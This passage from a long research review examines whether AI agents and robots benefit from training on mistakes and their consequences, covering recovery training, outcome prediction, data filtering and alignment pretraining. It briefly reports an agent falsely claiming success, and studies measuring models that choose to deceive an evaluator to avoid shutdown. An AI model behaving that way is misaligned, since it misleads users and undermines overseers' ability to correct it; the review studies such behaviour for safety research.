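A world model trained only on successes gave a gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points. Adding failures to the first stage gave another 0.3 to 1.6 points, which was less than the success-only gain on most of these tests. The matched pairs added a further 0.6 to 2.7 points.

When Liu and colleagues paired each success with a random failure from the same task, the success rate fell to 78.3% on standard RoboTwin and 95.5% on LIBERO, below that of the policy with no world model. A success and a randomly chosen failure differ in layout and timing as well as outcome, so a model can tell them apart without learning anything about grasping.

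On a real robot, WorldGuide's policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two existing policies, but there were too few trials to show whether it is better. After an error, all the policies often repeated the same unsuccessful movement. WorldGuide's policy had learned from a model that could recognise failure, but its examples of what to do came from experts, who had rarely needed to try again.

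### Another agent's mistakes

Failures in a dataset are most useful if they are the ones the learner is going to make. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. Across 31 simulated tasks, the study compared an active agent, which gathered its own data, with a passive agent, which could not act but trained on the active agent's complete record, including its early mistakes and later successes.

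The passive agent often did worse anyway. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal, although both had the same data. The places along the active agent's final route appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent's route. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a missing feedback loop. When a world model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, an active agent goes there, finds none, and adds that experience to its data. A passive agent can't correct its model this way, so the error remains. Unlike MILO, DreamerV3 has no penalty for going where its predictions are unreliable.

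Chen and colleagues also split the active agent's record into expert, suboptimal and mixed sets. The expert set was the second half of the record, when the agent was already competent. Passive agents trained only on this set made larger prediction errors in their own test episodes and performed worse than passive agents trained on the full record. The full record was also twice as large, so its advantage may not come entirely from the early mistakes it included.

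Deliberate exploration helped in some cases. The researchers had an agent seek out situations where several copies of its world model disagreed. Passive agents trained on the resulting data generally did better at the task than the exploring agent. But on two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving objects with an arm, purely exploratory data gave much worse results than task-directed data. Most of the exploration had nothing to do with the task. Rewarding the data-gathering agent for both task progress and exploration worked better for the running robot, though the best balance varied from task to task.

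The least demanding remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own attempts, including its mistakes. When about 10% of its data came from these attempts, it generally matched the active agent. Chen and colleagues then let it act only when its world model's error on new episodes exceeded 1.35 times the error on recorded ones. The results were similar, with an average of 5.7% of the data self-collected.

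## Do language agents improve when trained on mistakes and their results?

A *language agent* is a language model that writes an action, such as a shell command or a mouse click, for software to carry out, then reads the result before writing the next action. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on transcripts of an expert's successful work, which is called behaviour cloning. Many then add transcripts that contain mistakes, and a model can learn three different things from these.

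Suppose an agent has to move report.txt into a folder called "archive", which doesn't exist yet, and it runs the command "mv report.txt archive". With no such folder, the command renames the file to "archive" and prints no warning. The agent lists the directory and finds that report.txt has gone. An expert takes over, restores the file's name, creates the folder and moves the file into it. Fine-tuning on this transcript minimises

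−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where x_t is the t-th token. The sum doesn't have to cover every token, and the lesson depends on which ones it covers:

- *Recovery*: the sum covers the expert's repair, with the mistake only as context. The model learns what to do after a mistake like this one.
- *Prediction*: the sum covers the directory listing. The model learns what the wrong command did.
- *Imitation*: the sum covers the wrong command. The model learns to run it.

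Recovery data differs from ordinary demonstrations only in that the good behaviour starts from a bad state. If training on it helps an agent, the agent probably had too few examples from bad states. The improvement doesn't show that the agent was ignorant of what its mistakes cause. Only training it to predict the results of its mistakes teaches that directly.

### Imitating the mistakes

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) produce transcripts much like the one above. A student model starts work on a software bug, and an expert model takes over at a random turn. The expert receives the whole history, with no hint that another model wrote it, and works to the end. Because the expert completes the run instead of supplying one action at a time, as in DAgger, the researchers can discard runs whose code fails the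 tests. They then train the student only on the expert's part.

A student model with 32 billion parameters fixed 31.2% of the bugs in a standard test set before this training and 40.0% after it. When the training also covered the student's own steps in the same runs, it fixed only 31.8%, so imitating those steps removed almost all of the gain. Many of the steps were probably reasonable, since every run ended in working code. For a student with 7 billion parameters, including its own steps made no difference.

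A few bad examples can lower an agent's score substantially. Lauffer and colleagues normally filter out runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. This filter removes only 45 runs, or 3.6% of the 32B student's data, all of which had passed the tests. Leaving them in lowered the student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

Labelling failures as failures doesn't seem to help much either. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of failed runs from web and software-tool tasks. Starting each run with a note that the attempt had failed improved results by only 0.4 to 0.8 points over training on the same runs without the note.

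Ding's own method changes the request instead. Suppose an agent asked to find a supplier under a certain price compares seven and finds one just above the limit. The run fails that request but would be a good answer to a slightly different one. One language model writes a new request that the run satisfies, and a second model checks that they match. Adding these relabelled runs improved results by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successes alone. The gain comes from turning failures into examples of good behaviour, so it gives little evidence about whether agents benefit from learning what mistakes cause.

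### Starting from a mistake

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, ran the most informative test of recovery training. Their agents operate a desktop computer with a mouse, a keyboard and, in most cases, a command line. The researchers built the test as follows:

1. Join everyday computer tasks into longer workflows, in which the output of one task feeds the next, and record the correct value at every step.
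2. Run six agents on the workflows. In each failed run, find the root cause, which is the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that put the task out of reach.
3. Repair any unrelated earlier mistakes, and replay the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause.
4. Let an agent take over from there, with the history so far and no warning.

The 619 failed runs gave 2,250 starting points. In one run, a user asks for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, fails to open his order history at step 3, continues anyway, and wrongly reports success at step 43. The median delay between a mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps, so an agent often has to question work that looked fine at the time.

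Agents that do well from a clean start are not necessarily good at noticing their own errors. Given three tries, Kimi-K3 completes 66.9% of ordinary desktop tasks, but it noticed between 7.8% and 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs, depending on the takeover point. OpenCUA-72B completes 5.1% of those tasks and noticed between 14.1% and 26.1% of its errors. The comparison slightly disadvantages Kimi-K3, because each agent faced its own failures and a strong agent's failures are likely to be subtler.

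Comparing two agents is fairer when both start from the same states. Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model to recover from mistakes, after which it completed 24.5% of the ordinary tasks, far fewer than Kimi-K3. Both models then took over Kimi-K3's failed runs immediately after the mistake. The smaller model finished the task from 16.6% of these states and Kimi-K3 from 11.6%. The smaller model still led when they took over five or ten steps after the mistake, but not at later points.

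The smaller model began as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. To produce its training examples, the researchers had it continue from failed runs with hints about what had gone wrong, and made the hints more specific if it kept failing. If none of the hints worked, a stronger model took over. The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and removed the hints, so the trained model had to spot the error without them. This produced 8,577 examples.

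More training on these workflows might have helped whatever the examples contained. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a matched control. They trained the same base model on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same number of tokens. These are the results, in per cent:

| Training data | Notices the error | Completes the task after an error | Completes ordinary tasks | Completes tasks on live websites |
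|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recovery runs | 35.2 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Successful runs produced about a quarter of the improvement in noticing errors and less than a third of the improvement on ordinary tasks. The gain on ordinary tasks is more surprising, because those tasks start without an error. It probably occurs because a model that completes 9% of its tasks makes many errors of its own, and the model learns from recovery runs how to continue after them. The training environment did not include the websites, so the benefit isn't limited to familiar applications.

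A high noticing score may reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to detect errors. A judge model checks whether the agent's reasoning after the takeover recognises a problem in the earlier work. Every test state contains an error, so an agent that always suspected one would score 100%. Every recovery example also contains an error, so the training could have taught the model this general suspicion. The better results on ordinary tasks suggest that any such suspicion did more good than harm.

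Agents also often noticed an error without fully repairing it, either leaving the wrong data in place or correcting only some of what depended on it. Across the six original agents, runs that noticed the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for runs that didn't. Even after recovery training, the Qwen model completed the task from only 1.9% of its own failed states.

The control is good evidence that the model lacked examples from bad states, but much weaker evidence about its knowledge of consequences, because the training never requires the model to predict what a mistake did. A good repair may include a diagnosis, so the model could learn some of this from repairs, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

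### Which bad states help?

Lauffer and colleagues found a similar result with software bugs instead of desktop tasks. A 32B student trained on a mixture of 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs scored 39.0%, compared with 34.4% after training on 2,000 full expert runs and 36.0% after 3,000. The expert was the same model throughout, so the main difference is that some of its work began where the student had left off. Scale AI notes that the student hasn't necessarily made a mistake by then, and may just have approached the bug differently than the expert would.

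Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMix*, looked more closely at which states to collect. A student model proposes each action and a judge model decides whether the action is sensible. If it isn't, the expert acts instead. The researchers also try out each rejected action separately, record the state it leads to and ask the expert what to do there. They compared this with other ways of collecting data for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. In all of them the expert supplies the actions that the student learns, and only the situations differ. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

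| Who acts while the data are collected | 2B student | 9B student |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| The student | 17.2 | 77.8 |
| Student or expert, chosen at random | 35.6 | 77.0 |
| The student, with the expert replacing rejected actions | 33.4 | 77.5 |
| The same, plus states that follow rejected actions | 40.9 | 78.7 |

For the small student, replacing every rejected action was hardly better than using the expert's own runs. Both methods keep the student's mistakes out of the data. Choosing at random whether the student or the expert acts leaves in about half of the mistakes, and it did slightly better than either. Adding the state after each rejected action did best by a clear margin. But these states are extra data, and Hsieh and colleagues did not test adding an equal number of ordinary examples instead.

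The small student got the worst results when it acted alone, probably because it almost never completed a task. Its data contained many mistakes but few situations from near the end of a successful run. MILO's simulated robots had a similar problem with random data. Recovery examples help less when a model seldom needs to recover. The larger student already completed a quarter of the tasks before training, and its scores after training with each of the five methods were within two points of each other.

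An agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed set of recovery examples gradually goes out of date. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding recovery practice to reinforcement learning. Its agent works in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output. In standard training, the agent attempts each task 16 times, and the algorithm makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *ReTerm* also saves the computer's state after some failed attempts, and later has the agent make 16 attempts to finish the task from there.

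The base model solved 20.2% of the 89 difficult terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's recoveries raised this to 25.8%. Standard reinforcement learning reached 28.0%, and reinforcement learning with recovery attempts reached 34.8%. This 6.8-point difference isolates the value of practising on recent failures, but it amounts to only about six tasks. The gain from fine-tuning is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on an equal number of ordinary successes for comparison.

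The agent in ReTerm also has an easier job than the one in CUA-Recovery, because its prompt states that the previous attempt failed. It practises repairing errors but has less need to notice them. Even so, it failed to recover from at least two-thirds of its errors in every category except misuse of commands.

### Predicting what an action leads to

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, come closer to testing whether agents benefit from learning consequences. Their method needs expert demonstrations and an environment where the agent can try things out, but no rewards. It works as follows:

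1. Take each state in the expert's demonstrations.
2. Choose several other actions that are possible there, mostly by asking the untrained agent what it would do.
3. Carry out each one and record what happens next.
4. Use the records in one of two ways, *implicit world modelling* or *self-reflection*.

In implicit world modelling, the agent trains to predict the next state from the current state and the action, for both the expert's actions and the alternatives. It then trains to imitate the demonstrations. The same network learns to predict results and to choose actions, so there is no separate simulator. In self-reflection, the agent sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

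Two examples show results that an expert's records would not contain. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a customer wants blue wireless headphones, and the agent is on a product page with a menu of colours. The expert selects blue. If the agent instead presses "Buy Now" straight away, it reaches a page thanking the customer for the purchase. In a customer-service task, the agent adds the word "and" to the name of a software function and gets the reply that no such action exists.

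All the alternatives are one step from the expert's path. In the corridor, the method would try both turns on every stone tile but never reach the lava, which is two steps from the path.

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on eight sets of tasks, and both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations. The average gain from world modelling was 5 points. Its largest gain was on WebShop, where the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. The average gain from self-reflection was 6.5 points, with the largest gains in planning trips under a budget and other constraints.

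The agents also did better on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, world modelling raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 80.5% to 85.9% on familiar kinds of task, and from 63.3% to 78.1% on tasks outside the training distribution. The other two models improved less on tasks outside the distribution, by 3.1 and 6.2 percentage points.

Extra demonstrations alone would probably not have had the same effect. Either method did better than imitation with all the demonstrations when given only an eighth of them on WebShop, or half on ALFWorld. But the methods needed many more interactions with the environment. For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues turned 21,031 demonstrated steps into 189,279 prediction examples. They say that world modelling used no more training updates than imitation, but this is hard to reconcile with the published settings.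 At a batch size of 16, one pass through the prediction examples takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes through the demonstrations take about 2,600.

Two further comparisons help to show which part of the method matters. In one, the agent wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. The other used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. It used the same expert actions and alternatives but left out the results. These are the 8B model's success rates, in per cent:

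| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Explanations without results | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Preferences without results | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| World modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Explanations written without the results did considerable harm, probably because the model made up some of the facts in them. The benefit of self-reflection therefore doesn't come simply from writing out reasons.

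Preference training produced about half as much improvement as world modelling, so an agent can learn something useful just from being told which action is worse. The comparison probably understates how much an agent can learn this way, because preference training was unstable. Performance collapsed within tens of updates, and the table gives the best results before the collapse.

World modelling also improved steadily as the researchers tried more alternatives in each state. This suggests the alternatives matter, although the improvement could also come from the training data each one adds. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives. With more, some were also good actions, but the agent still had to explain why they were worse.

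Later reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between imitation and the other two methods in some cases and widened it in others, but imitation never overtook them. On WebShop, the 3B model reached 82.0% when reinforcement learning followed imitation and 92.2% when it followed world modelling. Agents that can practise with rewards discover many consequences for themselves, but in this test they still benefited from being trained on consequences beforehand.

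### Better actions without better predictions

An agent might gain from prediction training without becoming any better at prediction, for instance because the extra text makes it more familiar with the format of web pages. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, measured both. They trained terminal agents with standard reinforcement learning, where the loss covers only the agent's own commands, and compared this with a version that adds a second term:

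loss = L_actions + λ × L_output.

L_output is the average prediction error on the terminal's responses, and λ is 0.05. The responses are already in the transcript, so the method needs no extra runs. The model can also learn from failed attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, standard training has no successful one to reinforce, but each attempt still shows what its commands did.

Shrivastava and colleagues scored how well each agent predicted the terminal's output in runs by a larger model. For an 8B model, standard training raised the success rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed its prediction error. An agent can therefore become much better at a task without getting much better at predicting what commands do. With the added term, success rose to 63.7% and the prediction error on the same kind of task fell from 0.29 to 0.07. On less familiar tasks, the error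 fell by about 30%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 8B model succeeded in 12 of 445 attempts after standard training and 23 with the added term. A 14B model went from 23 successes to 48. Both counts about doubled, but from a low base. A third model, which had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, went from 34 successes to 35.

Predicting results and copying an expert seem to teach partly the same thing. On the 100 held-out tasks, the 8B model trained with the added term but no demonstrations did as well as the model given demonstrations and standard training. On Terminal-Bench, it closed about half the gap to that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from its own attempts how a terminal responds, but that demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which commands to try first.

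They then turned the rewards off and trained their best 8B agent for another 100 updates on prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. These figures are the best results during the extra training. For all three sets, the researchers had to remove runs with malformed commands, because otherwise an agent facing hard tasks mostly learns to predict its own error messages.

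Training may have worked best on the Python tasks because Python errors usually point to the line that needs fixing. In the third set, success often depended on files and settings that the terminal didn't display, so the agent learned less about what to do from predicting the output.

Too much weight on prediction can also distort the agent's choice of actions. When that weight, λ, was 0.1, performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some agents kept repeating actions that had easily predicted output but did nothing useful for the task.

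## Can a model learn what bad actions do without seeing them done?

Robots and language agents often improved when researchers added records of bad actions and their results to the training data. Such records take effort to collect and can do harm if the model copies them. A model could plausibly get the same knowledge in three other ways. If an expert pursues many different goals, the demonstrations eventually cover almost every situation. If the expert experiments, a model that imitates the expert can learn how to find things out. And a language model is trained on text about accidents, crimes and errors long before it is trained on demonstrations.

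### Many errands in one building

In the corridor, turning left is off the path only because the expert is always heading for the door. If the expert also had to read notices on the walls and collect parcels from side rooms, the recordings would soon contain turns in both directions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that seems to support this argument. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this tile eventually" or "be on that tile at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth n if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem holds that the choices of a competent agent reveal what every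 action does. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a tile is slippery, and a step forward from it succeeds with probability P, which the observer doesn't know.

1. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives. Over 100 attempts at the step, the agent must get either at most k successes or more than k. It commits itself with its first action, for example by turning left for the first alternative and right for the second.
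2. A competent agent commits to whichever alternative is more likely. It turns right when k is 0 and left when k is 100.
3. The observer repeats the question for every k and notes where the answer changes. If P is 0.7, this happens near k = 70.

The observer needs only the first action each time, so nobody has to make the 100 attempts. A less reliable agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, which makes it harder to tell where the answer changes. For P = 0.7, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07.

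The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Lava that ends the episode breaks this assumption, because the agent can't leave it. The theorem therefore covers puddles but not deaths, and irreversible mistakes are often the ones where ignorance does the most harm. The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events. For an accident that happens once in a thousand steps, the same agent's choices determine the probability only to within 0.0047, nearly five times its true value.

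The theorem doesn't apply to a narrow expert, which has only one goal, because the proof requires many. The proof's goals are also unusual. Those that reveal what happens when the agent steps onto a red tile require it to do so repeatedly. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent has to be competent only at a small set of such goals, and that other sets would probably work. But an agent that is only ever given sensible tasks may never face a goal that depends on what the red tiles do.

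Having many goals is also not enough if each one is simple. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, nobody can work out any transition probability from its choices. Their main theorem also gives no guarantee for goals of depth 1 in general. Vafa and colleagues' shortest-path taxi model is a practical example. Each of its goals was of the form "eventually reach this corner", which has depth 1. The model could reach destinations all over Manhattan but usually failed after a detour.

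The theorem also doesn't explain where a competent agent's knowledge comes from. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the agent learned from the record of a policy that acted at random in a world with 20 states and five actions, so its data included bad actions as well as good ones. The agent still failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates the researchers extracted from it were accurate on average. The theorem does support the case for wider data, because it implies that a model that doesn't know what the red tiles do must do badly at some goals.

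In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. He also shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve. The extension to partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true state and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know how the underlying world works. An agent can therefore excel at every task whose success it can see while knowing nothing about damage it never sees.

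*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. When Richens and colleagues say that an agent has a world model, they mean only that an observer could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. They do not claim that the agent uses those probabilities to plan.

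### Copying an expert who experiments

A cloned policy could also learn how to discover consequences instead of learning them directly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with a small artificial world of five variables, A to E. In each episode, some variables influence others in a new pattern. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the rest. It then receives a target, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it found to choose the best variable to change.

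The researchers trained an agent to copy the expert by plain behaviour cloning. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent in worlds where the best way to raise E was to change D. The agent carried out the experiments, detected the new influence and used it. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever setting had given the highest value of E.

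A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

This is an exception to the claim that demonstrations teach only what the expert already knew. But the expert in these recordings changed D in every training episode, so no action was missing from the data. The agent had seen the action before, though not with this result, whereas the walker in the corridor has never seen anyone step onto a red tile. Lampinen and colleagues say that the data must include interventions and their results, and that learning from purely positive examples can be difficult without active correction.

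The experiments in this world also carry no penalty, but a walker that copies an expert who tries every tile once will try the lava too. It would be safer to copy an expert who prods unfamiliar tiles with a stick, but the demonstrations would have to include the prodding, and an expert who already knows the building has no reason to do it.

Explanations can also determine which rule a model learns when its training data fits several. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and agents weren't told which of these properties determined the reward. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in all three, so the actions and rewards fitted three rules equally well. The researchers had some agents also predict written explanations that mentioned only shape, and others predict explanations that mentioned only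 texture. When a different object was later the odd one out in each property, the agents followed the property their explanations had mentioned.

An explanation works here because, unlike the actions, it depends on the hidden rule. The corridor expert could likewise say at the start of each walk that the red tiles are lava. The explanation has to be true, though. Lampinen and colleagues' simulated world supplied correct explanations, but Zhang and colleagues' shopping agent got much worse when it trained on explanations it had written without seeing any results.

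Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They put four worked examples in its prompt, and the hidden property in these was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then find the third property by experiment if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not reliably without them. The model had presumably read many accounts of people testing things, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them.

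### What a language model has already read

*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the web, books and other sources. By the time developers fine-tune the model on good conversations, it has already been trained on accident reports, court records and complaints about deleted files. The two-worlds argument assumes that all of the learner's data comes from the expert, which isn't true of any ordinary language model.

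A model can't learn everything about an action's consequences from text. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agents had already trained on plenty of text about computers, but one of them still got much better at predicting a terminal's output when it trained on real examples. A model can learn what the command "mv" does from a manual, but not whether a particular machine has a folder called "archive".

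In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether unpleasant training text matters for more general kinds of harm. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps.

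One hypothesis is that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to store several concepts along overlapping directions in its internal activity. In a toy network, researchers measured how much each concept's direction overlapped with its nearest neighbour's. Concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped most, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the data, pushing a model away from it will also disturb other concepts.

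The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual components in the language models. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% forum text than in the model with none. But the model with forum text had more components that were especially good at distinguishing toxic text from other text, and these are the ones that matter for steering. *Steering* shifts the activity of selected components away from the toxic direction while the model writes.

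The next table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% forum text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better for both:

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% forum | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
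| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on the forum data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged its general language more than the clean model's, so weak steering gives a fairer comparison. With weak steering, the two models' losses are nearly equal, and the forum-trained model is less than half as toxic. The forum data helped least with supervised fine-tuning, the treatment closest to imitating good behaviour.

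Under steering, toxicity was lowest with a 10% share of forum text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the turning point came at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with forum text trained on more text in total. They did not test adding an equal amount of harmless text instead.

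Toxicity is a property of the text, so a model can learn to recognise an insult without learning how it affects the reader. These results are therefore more about recognising bad behaviour than predicting its effects.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closer to teaching models the effects of bad actions. They rewrote harmful web pages to keep the factual content and explain why the behaviour was unsafe. They also turned the worst pages into requests followed by refusals. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. The models that never received it were trained only on safe text, and with ordinary sampling they were the least safe immediately after pretraining. Those that started with safe text and received the rewritten pages later were the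 safest.

This is some of the best evidence that training only on good examples leaves a language model worse off. But the rewritten material contained both explanations of harm and examples of refusing, so part of the gain could come from practice at refusing rather than from knowledge of consequences.

### Not knowing how, and not knowing that

Developers nevertheless remove harmful text from pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and personal information before a separate stage of safety training. Whether this filtering leaves a harmful gap in a model's knowledge depends on what the model fails to learn as a result.

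People can know that releasing a pathogen would kill people without knowing how to grow one. A model that talks to the public is probably better off not knowing how to grow one, but if it doesn't know that a release would kill people, it has less reason to refuse to help. Agents often know how to take an action without knowing its consequences. For example, an agent can know exactly how to type a command but not know that it will overwrite the only copy of a report.

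O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce the first kind of ignorance. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. These models scored no better than chance on one test of the dangerous material and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

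But the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so an agent that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed. The filter may also have removed some warnings, because a laboratory protocol and an article about its dangers contain many of the same words. A model that lacks both could still follow a protocol it finds and have less reason to stop.

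These results seem to contradict those on toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, which don't need such knowledge. A model can be rude using words it learned from polite text, but it can't easily deduce the details of a laboratory technique from unrelated text.

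Rathi and Radford refine this explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The effect was larger in larger models. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30.

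They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others, even though one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble telling the two apart. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

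Rathi and Radford attribute this to the first model learning to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. This method doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words. It is also limited, since the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

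A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar behaves like the pessimistic learner in the corridor. This is enough when the model should refuse a whole subject, but not when it must answer one medical question and refuse the next because only the second answer would hurt someone.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining data also contain a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI), much of it about machines that deceive or escape their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model behave like the AI it describes. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were each trained on ordinary data plus a set of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one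 set and badly in the other, and both sets discuss why it did not choose the alternative.

The test consists of 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an evaluator to avoid being shut down. These are the percentages of misaligned choices, before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
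| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing well | 9 | 6 |

Unlike in the toxicity experiments, removing the bad material helped here, but adding good examples helped much more, even with all the bad material still in the data. Tice and colleagues note that the good examples often show the AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the model with filtered data was trained on very few descriptions of such choices and probably hasn't learned what is at stake. This is plausible, but testing it would require a fifth model, trained on stories of well-behaved AIs in which no bad option ever comes up.

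All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary-data model. The second result resembles Li and colleagues' finding, but it did not hold in every version of the experiment. Some models that were trained on stories about badly behaved AIs only late in pretraining were still worse after fine-tuning.

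The test is about what an AI would do, so it mainly measures how the model predicts AIs will behave. A model could predict exactly what harm each option would cause and still choose the bad one because AIs do so in the stories it was trained on. Training on better stories might correct its predictions about AIs without teaching it anything new about consequences.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

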